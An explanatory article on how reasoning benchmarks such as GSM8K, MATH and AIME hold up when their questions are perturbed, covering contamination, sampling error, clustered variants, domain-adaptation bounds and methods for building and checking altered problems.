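# Reasoning benchmarks under perturbation: whether language model scores survive changes in the input

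## Benchmarks, perturbations and distribution shift: the basic ideas

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers that researchers use to estimate how well a language model reasons. A perturbation benchmark consists of slightly altered versions of such questions, which researchers use to check whether the model's score holds up. For example, suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If the problem also mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small, the answer is still 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave this longer version to OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B. Both models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

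One wrong reply proves little, and pupils make slips of this kind too, but it casts doubt on the usual reading of a score. Someone who learns that a model solved 95% of a list of grade-school problems will probably conclude that it can do grade-school arithmetic, including problems that are not on the list. If the score drops when the problems are changed in ways that leave the arithmetic the same, that conclusion is not justified. The benchmark may then lack construct validity (the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures), and the 95% may reflect the model's performance on those particular problems more than its general ability.

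### How researchers prompt and grade a model

A benchmark's test set is its list of questions. For each question, the researcher sends the model a prompt, meaning the question plus any instructions, and compares the final answer in the reply with an answer key. Accuracy is the number of correct final answers divided by the number of questions. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a Korean language model, reprints a typical prompt that instructs the model to think step by step and put the final answer in a box on the last line. The problem is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. (In ordinary notation, b + 7 has to divide 9b + 7, which happens only if b + 7 divides 56. The only such bases are 21 and 49, which add up to 70.) A program then checks whether the answer in the box is 70.

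Grading a boxed answer takes some care, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer and a reply can break off before giving one. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that scores models on newly held mathematics competitions, collected four replies per question and averaged the results. A parser converted each answer into an algebraic expression, a language model judged the answer separately, and people inspected the cases where the two disagreed. By August 2026 the project had dropped the parser. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model acting as sole judge reached the correct verdict on 99.65% of earlier replies. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) points out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. These grading methods count such solutions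 as correct because they check only the final answer.

Prompts also differ in whether they contain examples. A few-shot prompt puts a handful of solved problems before the question so that the model can continue the pattern. These examples do not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, gives eight as the standard number of examples for competition problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues used eight for their grade-school problems.

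Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The researcher either includes worked solutions among the examples or adds an instruction such as "think step by step". The journalist John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), dates the technique to 2022. Training experiments a year earlier had already shown mixed results from written steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when trained to answer directly. But on harder competition problems, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, found that models did worse if they wrote a solution first, because they could not yet make good use of their own steps.

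Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of steps without any special prompt. Researchers dispute whether the chain records how the model got its answer. Quanta Magazine describes one experiment in which strings of dots could substitute for readable steps, so a sensible-looking chain is weak evidence of sensible reasoning.

### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

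Three collections of mathematics problems supply many of the originals that researchers perturb. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, published GSM8K (for "Grade School Math 8K") in 2021. It holds about 8,500 word problems written by people, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Each solution takes between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and ends in a single number. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. Cobbe and colleagues tried to avoid problems that share a template, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to invalidate them. Extrapolating from results at the time, they also estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), Barker,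 Lakha and colleagues measured 94% accuracy on 2,000 GSM8K problems for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has about 120 billion parameters, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the 2021 estimate.

MATH, a dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, is much harder. Its 12,500 problems (7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing) come from American high-school competitions and cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Each has a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Answers can be plain numbers, fractions, polynomials or matrices, so the dataset prescribes a format, and a program converts equivalent forms to a single one before comparing the model's answer with the key. In 2021, language models got between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems right. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who did not like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

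AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest that researchers also use as a benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America invites at least the top 2.5% of entrants from one of its easier contests and the top 5% from another. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. Each year's contest has two versions with different questions, so a year's benchmark has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Balunovic and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 problems, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants.

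All three are now too easy to separate the strongest models. Dekoninck and colleagues retired MathArena's competition benchmarks, citing saturation and possible contamination, and now draw their questions from recent research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on these newer questions in late 2026, has an expected score of 80.6%. Old results on GSM8K and its relatives are still useful for learning how scores change when questions are altered, but they are little help in judging how capable the best models are now.

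### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs to which people apply its score. For an input x and its correct answer y, the joint distribution is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). A shift can change p(x), which is how often the input occurs, or p(y | x), which is the rule that links the input to its answer.

Often the inputs change but the task does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Barker and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. In the original problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36. In both, the solver calculates May's sales as a fraction of April's and adds the two months together.

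The rule itself can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, the answer to "How many planets orbit the Sun?" changed from nine to eight in August 2006, although the question stayed the same.

A change of users or setting can alter both factors at once. Benchmark questions are complete and cleanly written, but a pupil who wants help with homework may leave out a number, misspell many words and ask a follow-up question. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their benchmarks present each problem on its own, whereas in practice people work with models interactively.

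In mathematics, the rule linking problems to answers hardly ever changes, because the text of a well-posed problem determines its answer. Nearly all mathematical perturbation benchmarks therefore test models under covariate shift, even when the edits look drastic.

The vocabulary of distribution shift comes from a time when a model learned from one specified dataset. Researchers split the dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on the other, and could say exactly how new inputs differed from the training data. The division of GSM8K into training and test problems follows that custom. A large language model, however, learns from much of the public web plus whatever data its developer buys or generates. Most developers do not publish what their training data contains, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given question lies inside the training distribution.

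A recent date doesn't guarantee that a problem is new. Balunovic and colleagues searched for the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME and found 8 already online in a similar form, though these were mostly the easier ones. Developers can also train a model on questions similar to a benchmark's. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-writing procedure on older research papers, obtained almost 6,000 questions, and trained a small model on another model's answers to them. On a version of one of their benchmarks, the small model's accuracy at telling true mathematical claims from false ones rose by 10.6 percentage points.

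Most commercial models are trained on data that nobody outside the company has seen, so anyone else who says a model failed because a question was "out of distribution" is guessing about that data. Perturbation studies avoid part of this problem by comparing the changed question with the original, since anyone can read both and see what changed.

### Contamination, and what a drop could mean

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Balunovic and colleagues also count cases where a developer uses benchmark scores to tune a model or choose between versions. They looked for contamination in AIME indirectly, by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams and using human results from both years to adjust for difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 problems than the human results would predict, often by 10 to 20 percentage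 points, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent tournament. The comparison assumes that a year which is harder for students is harder for models to a similar degree. Errors in that assumption might explain small gaps, but they could hardly explain one of 40 points.

If a model scores lower on altered questions than on the originals, it may have memorised the originals. In that case, the original score overstates the model's ability, and the lower score is more accurate. Such a model would show a similar drop on new questions of equal difficulty, so the kind of alteration hardly matters.

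Reliance on surface cues is a different failing. A cue is a word or pattern that usually goes with a certain operation, and a model can score well by following it as long as the two occur together. The kiwi replies appear to be an example. A model reciting a stored answer to the shorter problem would have correctly given 190. Subtracting the five suggests a habit of turning every number into an operation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues saw models treat "discount" as a signal to multiply regardless of context. Exposing such a habit requires a question on which the cue and the correct method lead to different answers. New questions in the old style would not expose it, because the cue would work on them too.

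Scores may also drop because the new item is harder. Larger numbers make arithmetic slips more likely, an extra clause may add a step, and a clumsy edit can make the wording ambiguous, so even a competent reasoner would lose points. Difficulty is then a confounder, meaning something other than the intended change that differs between originals and variants and could explain the drop. One safeguard is to give both versions to people and see whether their scores drop too. Memorisation, surface cues and added difficulty can all contribute to the same drop, in different proportions for different models, and the size of the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

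### Tests of this kind before large language models

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added misleading sentences to SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. For example, one question asks which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. A misleading sentence for that paragraph says that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, which shares words with the question but doesn't change the answer. A program built such sentences by altering the question's names and numbers and inserting a made-up answer, crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the test used whichever sentence lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human scores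 also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%. But when one added sentence was chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points while one of the better models lost 33, so confusing text cannot explain most of the models' drop. Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability, meaning that the models failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. For a test to be fair, they required that a human would still accept the answer as correct and that the altered example stay close to the original.

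Two proposals in 2020 aimed to make such tests a routine part of evaluation. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the makers of a dataset edit their own test questions by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set, and one of the measures counts a set as solved only if the model answers every question in it correctly. A model that overlooks the edited words repeats its old answer and fails. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList the same year, borrowing from software testing. The tester lists the abilities that a system needs, such as handling negation, and writes templates that generate many short examples for each. Some examples test the ability directly. Others change a detail that should not matter, such as the city in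 an airline review, and require the predicted sentiment to stay the same. A third kind makes a change whose effect has a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to the review must not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

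## What statistics guarantees about a score on a fixed test set

Like an opinion poll, a benchmark uses a sample to estimate something about a larger population, in this case a model's accuracy on a distribution of questions. The score is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy if the benchmark's makers drew the questions independently from the distribution and nothing about the model depended on which questions they drew. Under the same conditions, the likely error shrinks at a known rate as the number of questions grows.

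The distribution is usually hypothetical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". For GSM8K, this might be every problem the same writers could have written under the same instructions. The idea fits AIME less well, because the people who set a contest choose problems that go well together.

### Sampling error

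Suppose the model has probability p of answering a random question from the distribution correctly. The number of correct answers out of n then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the score (its typical distance from p) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The true accuracy p is unknown, so researchers use the observed score in its place when they calculate the standard error. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p.

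For a model that scores 95% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319), or 0.6 percentage points, for a margin of plus or minus 1.2 points. A model that scores 90% on one year's 30 AIME problems has a standard error of 5.5 points and a margin of about 11. That range extends above 100%, a sign that the formula works poorly for short tests and scores near the top. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* instead uses the Wilson interval, which contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that p. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 74% to 97%.

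Some of this error comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Averaging several replies per question reduces that part. In an example where Miller assumes that questions are spread evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial, four replies per question (the number MathArena collects) halve the variance of the score. Unlimited replies would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

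Comparisons need less data if both scores come from the same questions. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Both models tend to fail on the hard questions, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. The same method works for comparing one model's answers to original questions and their variants. Suppose a model scores 95% on 1,319 originals and 93.5% on one variant of each. If a researcher treats the two tests as unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is 1.8 points, so the 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. If the researcher pairs each original with its variant and the correlation between the answers is 0.5, the margin is 1.3 points and the drop is statistically significant.

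### Many variants of the same question

Perturbation benchmarks often include dozens of variants of each original problem. A model will probably solve most variants of a word problem or fail most of them, depending on whether it interprets the situation correctly. After twenty replies to variants of one problem, the twenty-first adds little information. The binomial formula treats the replies as independent, so it gives a standard error that is too small.

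Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. If each template has m variants, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two variants of the same template, the variance of the score is

1 + (m − 1)r

times its binomial value. Each answer contributes its own variance, and it also shares a fraction r of that variance with each of the other m − 1 answers from its template. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

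A benchmark with 100 templates and 50 variants of each has 5,000 items. At r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so those items provide about as much information as 196 independent questions. For a model that scores 90%, the margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with 0.8 if all the items were independent. The effective sample size would be about 850 at r = 0.1 and 100 at r = 1. At r = 0.5, adding variants of the same 100 templates could not raise it above 200, but adding templates could.

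Correlations of this kind are large enough to matter on real benchmarks. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points with the usual formula and 1.62 with the formula that allows for clusters, a ratio that corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one.

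Clustering also affects studies that generate many complete test sets from the same templates. If every set contains one variant of each template, the scores may vary little from set to set. That spread reflects only the changes in names and numbers, not the variation that would come from choosing different templates. ICLR Blogposts found that scores on the GSM-Symbolic sets varied less than the binomial model predicts, and suggested that the likely reason is the correlation between sets that share templates.

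Researchers have two common remedies. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used both in a re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic, where 8 of 20 models showed a statistically significant change. One remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · V + u.

Here V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is the template's difficulty, which the regression treats as a random draw from a normal distribution. The coefficient b estimates the effect of changing an original to a variant, after adjusting for template difficulty.

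The other remedy is to resample by template. The researcher draws 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and takes all the questions from each. After repeating the analysis on 2,000 such samples, the researcher reports the range of the middle 95% of the estimates. Długosz and colleagues turned to resampling after some of their single regression fits failed to converge, and the two approaches disagreed about significance in several cases. Resampling also has an advantage when a change hurts some templates much more than others, because it preserves the change's effect on each template, while the regression above uses a single b for all of them.

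### When the model depends on the test questions

Contamination breaks the condition that the model must not depend on the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 80% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test set. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. The standard error does not account for this 4-point bias, and a longer test with the same share of memorised questions only narrows the interval around 84% instead of 80%.

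A score can also become too high without any training on the test questions. A team may test a model, adjust it, test it again and keep whichever version scored higher. Each choice uses a little information about the test set. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and Blum and Hardt (2015) explain why it matters in *The Ladder*. If k models are fixed in advance and tested on n questions, the probability that any of their scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). With 1,319 questions and 95% confidence, this puts a single model's score within 3.7 points of its true accuracy, and all the scores of 100 models within 5.6 points. These margins are wider than the binomial one because they hold at any level of accuracy. The number of models matters little because the margin depends on it only through its logarithm.

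This bound no longer applies once the choice of a model depends on earlier scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which someone generates k sets of random answers to a test of n yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and lets them vote on each question. Each remaining set agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 random sets, the vote would score about 71% on the test but would still get only about half of new questions right. In general, the error can grow like √(k/n) when the choice of models depends on earlier scores, while it grows like √(log k / n) when the models are fixed in advance.

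Ordinary model development seems to cause much less overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants tuned their models against a public leaderboard and a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* offers two partial explanations. Competing models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set than the worst case allows. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, which filters out small gains due to luck. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

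These findings are less reassuring for language models. Kaggle withholds its test answers, so entrants learn only their scores, but the answers to GSM8K and MATH are public, so developers can learn far more. Theorems about feedback from scores don't limit how much this extra information can raise a result.

### Applying a score to other inputs

Even an uncontaminated score applies only to the distribution that the questions came from. To extend it to other inputs, one needs a further guarantee. The best-known is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the source distribution, on which a model was trained, and T the target distribution, on which people want to use it. For any predictor h in a class H of possible predictors,

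target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong. The divergence d(S, T) compares how often two predictors in H disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of predictors in H. The last term, λ, is the joint error, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single predictor in H can achieve. If λ is large, no predictor in H does well on both distributions. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, training on source data alone then offers no hope of a good target predictor.

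*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines the short proof. Let h* be the predictor with the smallest joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5%, ½ d(S, T) is 20 points and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 27%. The true error could be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case.

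For a language model with unknown training data, an outsider can't calculate any of the terms. Estimating the source error requires a sample from the training distribution. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both distributions, and the divergence also depends on H. A large neural network can represent so many predictors that some pair will probably agree on nearly all of one distribution and disagree on much of the other, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Estimating the joint error usually requires target questions with known answers, and someone with enough of those could test the model on them directly. There is good reason to think the joint error is small in mathematics, where one correct method works on both distributions, but this reasoning doesn't give its value.

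Treating the benchmark as the source instead helps only a little. The benchmark score then estimates the source error, but only if there was no contamination, and checking that again requires the unknown training data. The other two terms are as hard to obtain as before.

The difficulty extends beyond this bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that two target problems can be consistent with the same source data and still require different answers, so no method that learns only from the source can guarantee success on both. For example, if every number in the source problems affects the answer, a learner has no evidence about what to do with the five small kiwis. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions about the two distributions would make learning possible in such cases. Perturbation benchmarks don't need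 these assumptions because their makers write target questions, work out the answers and count the model's errors.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, co-author of *The Ladder*, argues that benchmarks have been useful despite these problems because rankings are more stable than scores. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. If a new set of questions lowers every model's score by ten points, the old scores are misleading but the order of the models is still correct.

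His main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. When researchers rebuilt its test set, accuracy fell but the order of the models changed little. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset to be as different from ImageNet as possible. It also has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but the categories are unrelated to ImageNet's, and an automatic procedure chose the images by their web captions, with no human labelling. They trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on it. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order.

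Blum and Hardt proved that a leaderboard can accurately track the best model through a very long series of adaptive submissions if it reports a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin. Keeping accurate scores for every submission is much harder. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that good models stay close to the best one after a small covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs), even if all of them get worse.

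Only a small shift is guaranteed to preserve one model's lead over another. If the shift changes no event's probability by more than δ, it changes each model's error by at most δ and the gap between two models by at most 2δ. A five-point lead is therefore safe if δ is two points, but may not be if δ is three. In the worst case, gaps between models are less stable than scores. Rankings survive larger shifts only if models' scores tend to rise and fall together, which happens when the same questions are hard for them. This has been observed in many image classifiers, but need not hold for other kinds of model.

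Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against extending their result to scores meant to measure a model's capabilities. They compared designs after retraining each one on the new data, whereas users of a language model want to know how a finished model will do on new inputs. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether any individual model's score would drop.

With language models, even the rankings are less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.51, so two benchmarks disagreed on average about one pair in four. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had had more practice at certain tasks,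 so they trained every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.74, and agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.56 to 0.82. This suggests that differences in preparation caused much of the disagreement, although the remedy requires a suitable training set and the ability to train every model compared.

The prompt can also change the order of the models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares the rankings of nine models under four conditions, which differ in whether the prompt contains examples, whether the model is told to write out its steps and how random the replies are. On GSM8K the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.37, where 1 means identical orders, and a typical model's best and worst positions were 3.9 places apart. Some of that movement may be due to chance, since models with nearly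 equal scores easily swap places. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which uses a test of 899 questions, treats gaps of less than about two points as too small to separate two models.

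## How perturbation benchmarks are built and scored

To build a perturbation benchmark, researchers start from questions with known answers and write altered questions whose answers they can be just as sure of. One short invented problem can illustrate the procedure:

> Mara spends $11 on ingredients and bakes 48 rolls. She packs the rolls in bags of 6 and sells every bag for $4. How much profit does she make?

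She fills 48 / 6 = 8 bags and takes in 8 × 4 = $32, so her profit is 32 − 11 = $21.

### From one problem to a template

The researcher first marks everything that can change: the name, the number of rolls r, the bag size b, the price p and the cost of ingredients c. The text becomes a template with gaps, and the answer becomes a formula:

profit = (r / b) · p − c.

Each variable then needs a range, such as 24 to 96 rolls, 4 to 12 rolls per bag, a price of $2 to $9 and a cost of $5 to $20. Ranges close to the original numbers keep the arithmetic about equally hard, which is why Mirzadeh and colleagues stayed close to the numbers in GSM8K.

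Some draws from these ranges make no sense. With 50 rolls in bags of 8, Mara would fill six and a quarter bags. With 24 rolls in bags of 12, a price of $2 a bag and a cost of $15, she would lose $11, so asking for her profit would be odd. The template therefore requires that b divide r and that (r / b) · p be greater than c. A program draws values at random, discards any draw that breaks either condition and inserts the rest into the text. For example, 72 rolls in bags of 8, at $5 a bag and a cost of $17, meet both conditions and give a profit of 9 × 5 − 17 = $28.

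Before using the template, the researcher puts the original values back in and checks that they meet the conditions and give $21. Reading some of the variants also helps, because a program that replaces Mara with Omar may leave "she" in the next sentence.

### The main types of perturbation

New numbers are only one possible change. The table shows what happens to Mara's problem under this and five others.

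| Change | Altered text | Correct answer | What a correct solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 72 rolls, bags of 8, $5 a bag, $17 for ingredients | $28 | Uses the same method on the new numbers |
| Rewording | "Mara's ingredients cost $11 and make 48 rolls. If she sells them all in bags of 6 at $4 a bag, what is her profit?" | $21 | Gives the same answer as before |
| Distractor | Adds "Nine of the rolls have poppy seeds." | $21 | Ignores the added sentence |
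| Hard perturbation | "She sells the first bag for $4 and each further bag for $1 more than the one before." | $49 | Adds up eight different prices |
| Larger instance | 9,744 rolls, bags of 28, $37 a bag, $5,869 for ingredients | $7,007 | Uses the same method with longer arithmetic |
| Missing information | Leaves out the price | None | Points out that the price is missing |

These changes detect different shortcuts. A model that has memorised "$21" for this story still passes on the reworded version but fails on new numbers. A model that has memorised the method (divide, multiply, subtract) passes on both. Neither kind of memory is enough to pass the hard perturbation, where the eight prices run from $4 to $11 and add up to $60, leaving $49 after costs. A model that follows the old method answers $21, so that error suggests it relied on memory.

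A template can't produce a hard perturbation, which changes the formula for the answer as well as the text. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students write hard perturbations of the most difficult MATH problems by hand, along with a simple perturbation of each problem that the original method still solves. The students had to change the answer while editing as little as possible. By definition, the hard versions also required more advanced mathematics, so some drop in scores would be expected even from a model that detected every edit.

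A perturbation can also add steps to a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues give the example of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Lowering the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Extra steps lower the score of any solver that makes occasional errors. With a 2% chance of error at each step, a solver would get 92% of four-step problems right and 85% of eight-step problems.

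Barker and colleagues list several other changes, including converting units (400 cents for $4) and inverting the question (stating the profit and asking for the price). *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) includes contradictory instructions and unanswerable questions. A program can't grade replies to unanswerable questions by comparing numbers, so Golsefid had a language model judge whether the tested model had recognised the problem.

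### Four ways to produce variants

*Hand-written templates* take the most labour per problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates, generated 50 variants from each, and read ten variants per template, or 1,000 problems in all. A program also searched the templates for original values left in by mistake. Typical errors are leftover values like these and conditions the writer overlooked.

*Problems turned into code* can handle questions whose answers require more than a one-line formula. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) rewrote each MATH problem as three functions: one draws the inputs, one writes the question and one calculates the answer. One original problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not next to each other after its letters are shuffled, which is 5/7. The program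 replaces SIXTEEN with made-up words of 6 to 16 letters, for which the answer is (n − 2) / n, where n is the number of letters.

Srivastava and colleagues converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems by hand, enough to include every problem that any of their 13 models had solved. They keep the code private and planned to publish three new sets of variants each quarter. Code that preserves the mathematics can still change other features of a problem. For instance, the made-up words are random strings of letters, which may be harder for a model to process than English words.

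A language model can write the code for a perturbation benchmark with less human work, but people have to correct a lot of it. For *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) had a model extract the variables from GSM8K problems, write a solution function for each problem and propose a range of values for each variable. Human checkers changed about 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the functions. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. The model proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fibre, but an odd number would make the number of white bolts a fraction, so the checkers allowed only even numbers.

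*Reversible text transformations* scramble a question by a fixed rule. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 of them to AIME problems. Reversing the word order, for example, would turn Mara's question into "make? she does profit much How". The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to decode the text before solving the problem. For each rule, one program scrambles the question and a second reconstructs the original, which proves that no information was lost. Once these programs exist, adding more questions takes almost no extra work.

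The typical error here is a formatting accident. Reversing the characters of a formula can put a backslash in front of the letter b, and some software reads that pair as a backspace and deletes the preceding character. Golikov and colleagues prevented this by inserting spaces after certain backslashes, and they made the same edit to the untransformed problems to keep the comparison fair. Models also had to decode the text within a limit of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply. A reply that reached the limit counted as wrong, so a model could lose points by using too many tokens to unscramble the text.

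*Rewriting by a language model* can produce natural-sounding variants of almost any question, but someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. Golsefid had a model generate 5,673 candidates from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. A program checked that the quantities were still there, and for most types of change a language model checked that the new text still implied the original. The checks rejected 1,200 candidates. Golsefid acknowledges that nobody compared the model judges with human annotators, so the judge may miss the same subtle changes of meaning that the writing model missed.

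Barker and colleagues restricted the language model's role further. Their model extracts a formula, proposes new numbers and lists the exact phrases to replace, and an ordinary program calculates the answer and makes the replacements. The typical error is to leave an old number in place where the text repeats it. One problem says that some chairs hold two people and later repeats that "the rest each had two people". If only one of these phrases changes, the text contradicts the new answer.

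Barker and colleagues took about 51 hours on a small workstation to generate their GSM8K variants. After the final audit, they kept variants for only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems, or 39%, compared with 94% and 96% in two collections of shorter, more regular problems. The problems that pass such an audit probably have simpler wording than the rest, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded problems.

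### Checking the variants

A template that reproduces the original answer can still be wrong. In the robe problem, the correct formula is the blue fibre plus half that amount, so 2 bolts of blue fibre give a total of 3. The wrong formula "blue fibre plus 1" also gives 3, but with 10 bolts of blue fibre it gives 11 instead of 15. Checking only the original values would miss this error, so someone has to read the formula or work out a few variants independently.

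The original benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. Qian and colleagues found seven such errors in GSM8K. Srivastava and colleagues found a MATH problem that asks for all solutions of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, but the key gives only 1 and omits −2. Some models had matched such faulty answers, which suggests memorisation, and they no longer did so on corrected variants. If the key had not been corrected, the points they lost would have looked like a failure to reason.

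Difficulty is harder to check than correctness. In a GSM8K problem that Qian and colleagues altered, Marisa gets $5 a day, buys 4 lollipops at 25 cents each and saves the rest for 5 days. In the variant, she gets $68 a day, buys 5 lollipops at 52 cents and saves for 76 days. The answer changes from $20 to $4,970.40. Both versions need the same steps, but the second has more room for arithmetic slips. (The model they quote made a different mistake: it added up the money she spent instead of the money she saved.)

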